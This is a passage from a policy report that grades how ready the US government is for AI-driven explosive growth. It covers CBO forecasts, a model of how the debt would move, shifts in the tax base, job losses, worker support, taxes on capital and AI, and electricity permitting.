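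History gives good reason to doubt that growth will become explosive. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that growth in output per person has stayed fairly steady for a century and a half, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. None of those technologies could do research, though, so the record doesn't rule out explosive growth.

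### What federal forecasters assume

The forecasts that Congress uses to write budgets include only a small boost from AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates what laws will cost, expects the economy to grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, according to its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The forecast lists generative AI as one of the factors supporting productivity. Dynan and colleagues report that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in CBO's projections for the coming decade, or about 1 percent in total. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

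This is a defensible central estimate. CBO has to give Congress one baseline, and if it counted on a boom, members would be tempted to spend the extra revenue before it arrived. But CBO (2026) based the forecast on economic developments up to December 3, 2025, before Anthropic reported any of this year's rise in automation. A single baseline also doesn't show Congress what would happen if growth were several times faster.

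President Trump's officials have been more optimistic. They projected growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, according to Lawder and Cowan. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, forecast 5 percent for 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) compared these forecasts with the published figures in August and found that output was still following the average private forecast from April. Growth of 5 percent a year would double the economy in 14 years, which would be remarkable for the United States but much closer to normal growth than to explosive growth.

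In a January 2026 report on AI and growth, the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left the countries that industrialised first far richer than the rest. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr outlined two scenarios in a May 2025 speech, one in which AI raises productivity gradually and one in which it transforms the economy. The second is the closest a senior Fed official has come to describing very fast growth, but the speech did not estimate how much tax the Treasury would collect.

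Scenarios from outside government are only somewhat more dramatic. Dynan and colleagues' most dramatic one adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth and leaves 6 percent fewer people in work. Economists at the Yale Budget Lab modelled productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). These cases are sensible to study, but none of the forecasts and scenarios here, federal or private, estimates how explosive growth would affect the federal budget. People who plan with CBO's baseline are the most likely to be surprised by such growth.

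### What faster growth would do to the debt

Federal debt held by the public was about 101 percent of GDP in 2026. Next year's figure depends on three things: the interest rate on the debt (i), the growth rate of the economy (g), and the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments (p, as a percentage of GDP). If d is this year's debt as a percentage of GDP, then next year's is:

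d × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + p

Debt relative to GDP rises with interest and falls with economic growth. The table applies the formula ten times, starting from 101 percent. Growth and interest rates are adjusted for inflation, and the first row uses values chosen to match CBO's projection of 120 percent in 2036.

| Case | Growth | Interest rate | Primary deficit | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
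| Close to CBO's baseline | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 120% of GDP |
| Faster growth, same interest rate | 5% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 91% |
| Faster growth, higher interest rate | 5% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 120% |
| The same, with a wider deficit | 5% | 4.8% | 5% | 149% |
| Higher interest rate, no extra growth | 1.8% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 159% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 10% | 2.1% | 30% |
| Explosive growth, very large deficit | 30% | 10% | 10% | 72% |

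Growth of 5 percent brings the debt down to 91 percent of GDP if interest rates stay where they are, but has no effect on it if rates rise by as much as growth does. Rates could plausibly rise because companies would borrow heavily to build data centres and power plants, and households expecting to be richer would save less. CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. The real effect would be slower than in the table, because the government pays the old rate on existing bonds until they mature. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose to lead the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold down inflation, which could allow lower rates.

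The worst case for the debt is that investors expect a boom that does not arrive. Interest rates then rise while growth stays at 1.8 percent, and debt reaches 159 percent of GDP. The government already spends $88 billion a month on interest (Fortune, 2026). Explosive growth would make the debt a minor problem, even with a deficit of 10 percent of GDP every year, if interest rates stayed well below the growth rate. If interest rates also rose to nearly 30 percent, the debt would reach about 200 percent of GDP with that deficit, and about 120 percent with a primary deficit of only 2.1 percent.

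More detailed studies also find that faster growth helps public finances less than one might hope. Dynan and colleagues estimate that raising annual productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points would make the economy 16 percent larger after 30 years. Debt would then be 39 percentage points below the 175 percent of GDP that CBO projects for 2056. Extra revenue accounts for only 2 of those points. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because current law ties existing retirees' benefits to prices rather than wages.

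This saving would last only if Congress let retirees fall further behind workers for decades and let defence and education take a shrinking share of national income. Congress has rarely done that. Apart from the biggest benefit programmes, spending has stayed roughly stable relative to GDP over long periods, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026), a Brookings working paper by economists there and at the Federal Reserve, considers a larger boost. According to Bove (2026), it finds that AI could cut $2.2 trillion from the deficit by 2036, when CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion. Disruption caused by AI could erase more than half of that saving. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

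### If income moves from wages to capital

The federal government depends heavily on taxing work. Income and payroll taxes come out of most people's pay automatically. Taxes on capital are easier to put off or avoid. An investor whose shares triple in value owes no tax on the gain until selling them, and if the investor dies first, the heirs may never owe tax on it.

Suppose the government collects 25 cents on each dollar of wages and 15 cents on each dollar of capital income (hypothetical but plausible figures). If 10 percent of GDP moves from wages to profits, revenue falls by 1 percent of GDP, nearly half of the primary deficit CBO projects for 2036. If Congress also spent about 2 percent of GDP on people who had lost their jobs, the primary deficit would rise to around 5 percent of GDP. In the table, debt reaches 149 percent of GDP with a deficit of that size, despite rapid growth.

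If growth were fast enough, the government would still have plenty of money even if revenue fell as a share of GDP. If that share fell from 17.5 to 13.5 percent while the economy doubled, the Treasury would collect over 50 percent more after inflation. The main danger is that companies could replace workers some years before the extra output arrived, or replace many workers without raising output much.

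The change would affect Social Security early because a tax on wages pays for most of it. CBO expects the program's retirement trust fund to run out of reserves in 2032, according to the think tank AEI, and lower total wages would bring that date forward. The law also bases new retirees' benefits partly on average wages, so if wages fell while profits soared, people retiring in a booming economy could receive smaller pensions than those who retired earlier. Congress would presumably intervene, and no budget baseline includes the cost.

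### What the economic data show so far

The AI boom is already visible in spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres and their power infrastructure will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent on canals, railways or highways at their peaks.

The AI investment boom has had a small effect on GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that extra spending on data centres and their equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. This spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the increase went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The accompanying stock market boom also encouraged shareholders to spend more. Together,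 the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

These estimates measure spending due to AI, not what AI helped people produce. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the productivity gains are just becoming visible "if you squint". In *What If?*, a companion page, he cautions that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its designers fitted it to calm periods. That makes the model a poor guide to explosive growth, and perhaps also to a crash. In the model, losing both the data centre boom and the AI stock gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year, well short of a recession.

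Other measures of productivity show no larger gains. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts productivity growth for how hard companies are working their existing staff and machines. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity on this measure rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and other Fed staff, concludes that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far, and that most companies use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

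The most worrying figures concern office work. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, found that the country has 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that companies have mostly held back on hiring rather than laid workers off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021.

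Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap, according to the report. The dates support that, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies could have replaced anyone with it. AI may well account for more of the recent shortfall than of the early shortfall, but the total does not show how much.

None of these data are strong evidence for or against explosive growth. If companies automate their research first and other firms adopt the results later, national statistics could look normal until the change was well advanced. The statistics would also give little early warning of budget problems, because the Treasury would learn of a drop in wages at about the same time as its tax receipts fell.

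### Counting lost jobs and supporting workers

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large employers to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill, because of AI.

Counting unfilled vacancies is a good idea, given what Burning Glass found, but it misses jobs that companies would have created without AI. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it to avoid bad publicity. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and in the first months almost no company answered yes. Government surveys of workers and businesses are less vulnerable to misreporting, although Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t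 keeping up with jobs* notes that standard data can struggle to capture the jobs that new technologies create.

Every state already has unemployment insurance, so it is the obvious way to get money to people quickly. In most states it lasts up to 26 weeks and replaces less than half of a typical worker's pay. A federal programme can automatically add weeks when a state's unemployment is high, and a fast-moving economy needs this kind of trigger. But the trigger depends on unemployment across the whole state, so it might never take effect if accountants and programmers lost their jobs while builders and nurses were in demand.

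The larger gap is that unemployment insurance generally covers only people who have worked recently, so it does little for a graduate who can't find a job. In 2021, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed a weekly allowance for job seekers with too little work history to qualify. That would help, but it would cost more, and it would still support people only temporarily when the change they face might be permanent.

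The states' computer systems are another weakness. In the pandemic, Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, largely because many states could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, some people received more than they had earned. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later estimated that fraud in the pandemic programmes had cost $100 billion to $135 billion. Better systems would be worth having even if AI never caused mass unemployment, and states would need years to build and test them.

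Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues for keeping people in work instead of compensating them for losing it. He would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and thinks a tight job market would give workers the power to demand better pay. The plan suits a gradual change, in which the revenue arrives before most of the job losses. Hiring and training several million caregivers within a year would be much harder, and some laid-off analysts would not want the job.

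### Taxing and owning capital

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Officials would have to decide what counts as a robot and which workers it replaced, and companies might respond by moving the work abroad. The tax would also discourage automation that makes everyone better off.

Amodei has suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. It would be simpler to collect but would raise little at first. On sales of $500 billion a year, it would bring in $15 billion, less than 1 percent of CBO's projected 2026 deficit. Replacing taxes on wages would require a far higher rate. The tax would also miss a company's internal use of its own models, which is where automated research takes place.

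Congress could instead raise taxes on all profits and capital gains, which would avoid having to define AI. But capital moves between countries more easily than workers do, and higher taxes on investment could slow the growth that the government hoped to share. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued for relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. Rich people who live off stocks would then pay tax whenever they spent money. Poor people would too, though the government could refund some of it to them.

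A public stake in AI companies would pay the most if AI made them very rich, which is also when the public would need it. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year to a national fund that would pay every adult. If the fund kept its shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years. If AI didn't make the companies very rich, the payments would be smaller, but the public would have committed very little. Dynan and colleagues list public ownership of capital as an option and think policies that work in many scenarios would be especially valuable.

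The Trump administration has already taken a public stake in a technology company, acquiring about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That deal was negotiated with one struggling firm and paid nothing to households. It also raises a conflict of interest that would be serious for self-improving AI, because a government whose pensions or dividends depended on AI companies' profits would lose money by telling those companies to slow down. A fund with independent managers and no shareholder votes would reduce the conflict, but voters who received a yearly cheque from it would still have a reason to oppose a pause.

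### Electricity

Washington has done more about electricity than about any of these measures, because the administration, the AI companies and power plant builders all want more of it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the power equipment they need. That October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider rules for connecting very large users to the grid faster. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. The bill, sponsored by Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, would shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits against projects.

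Quicker permits are useful, but they do not fix the shortages of gas turbines, transformers and electricians. Environmental groups object that faster reviews will miss real damage. Households worry that they will pay for power lines built for data centres, and if the boom ends early, they may have to keep paying for lines that nobody uses.

More electricity would relieve one of the main physical limits on growth, and it would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Unlike the other economic measures, it could also bring an explosion closer by letting companies run more chips. An administration that expands the power supply but does little about jobs or tax revenue is not preparing for the effects of the growth it is supporting.

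### Grade: only talked about

This task counts as "begun" only if budget offices model very fast growth and agencies collect better data on jobs. The government has made some progress on data. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and the AI Action Plan called for a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers and plan for several scenarios. Scott Kupor also covers jobs for the president's task force. But CBO's published projections contain nothing close to explosive growth, and the government has no worker support or new source of revenue set to start if AI takes over a large share of the country's work.

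Congress could fix the first problem by having its budget committees, which often request special analyses from CBO, send a letter asking for one on fast growth. The analysis could cover growth of 5, 10 and 30 percent, and also vary interest rates and workers' share of income. The estimates would be very uncertain, but they would show which taxes would stop raising enough revenue first, and how soon. The Labor Department could also ask each state to test how quickly it could pay unemployment benefits to ten times the usual number of claimants.
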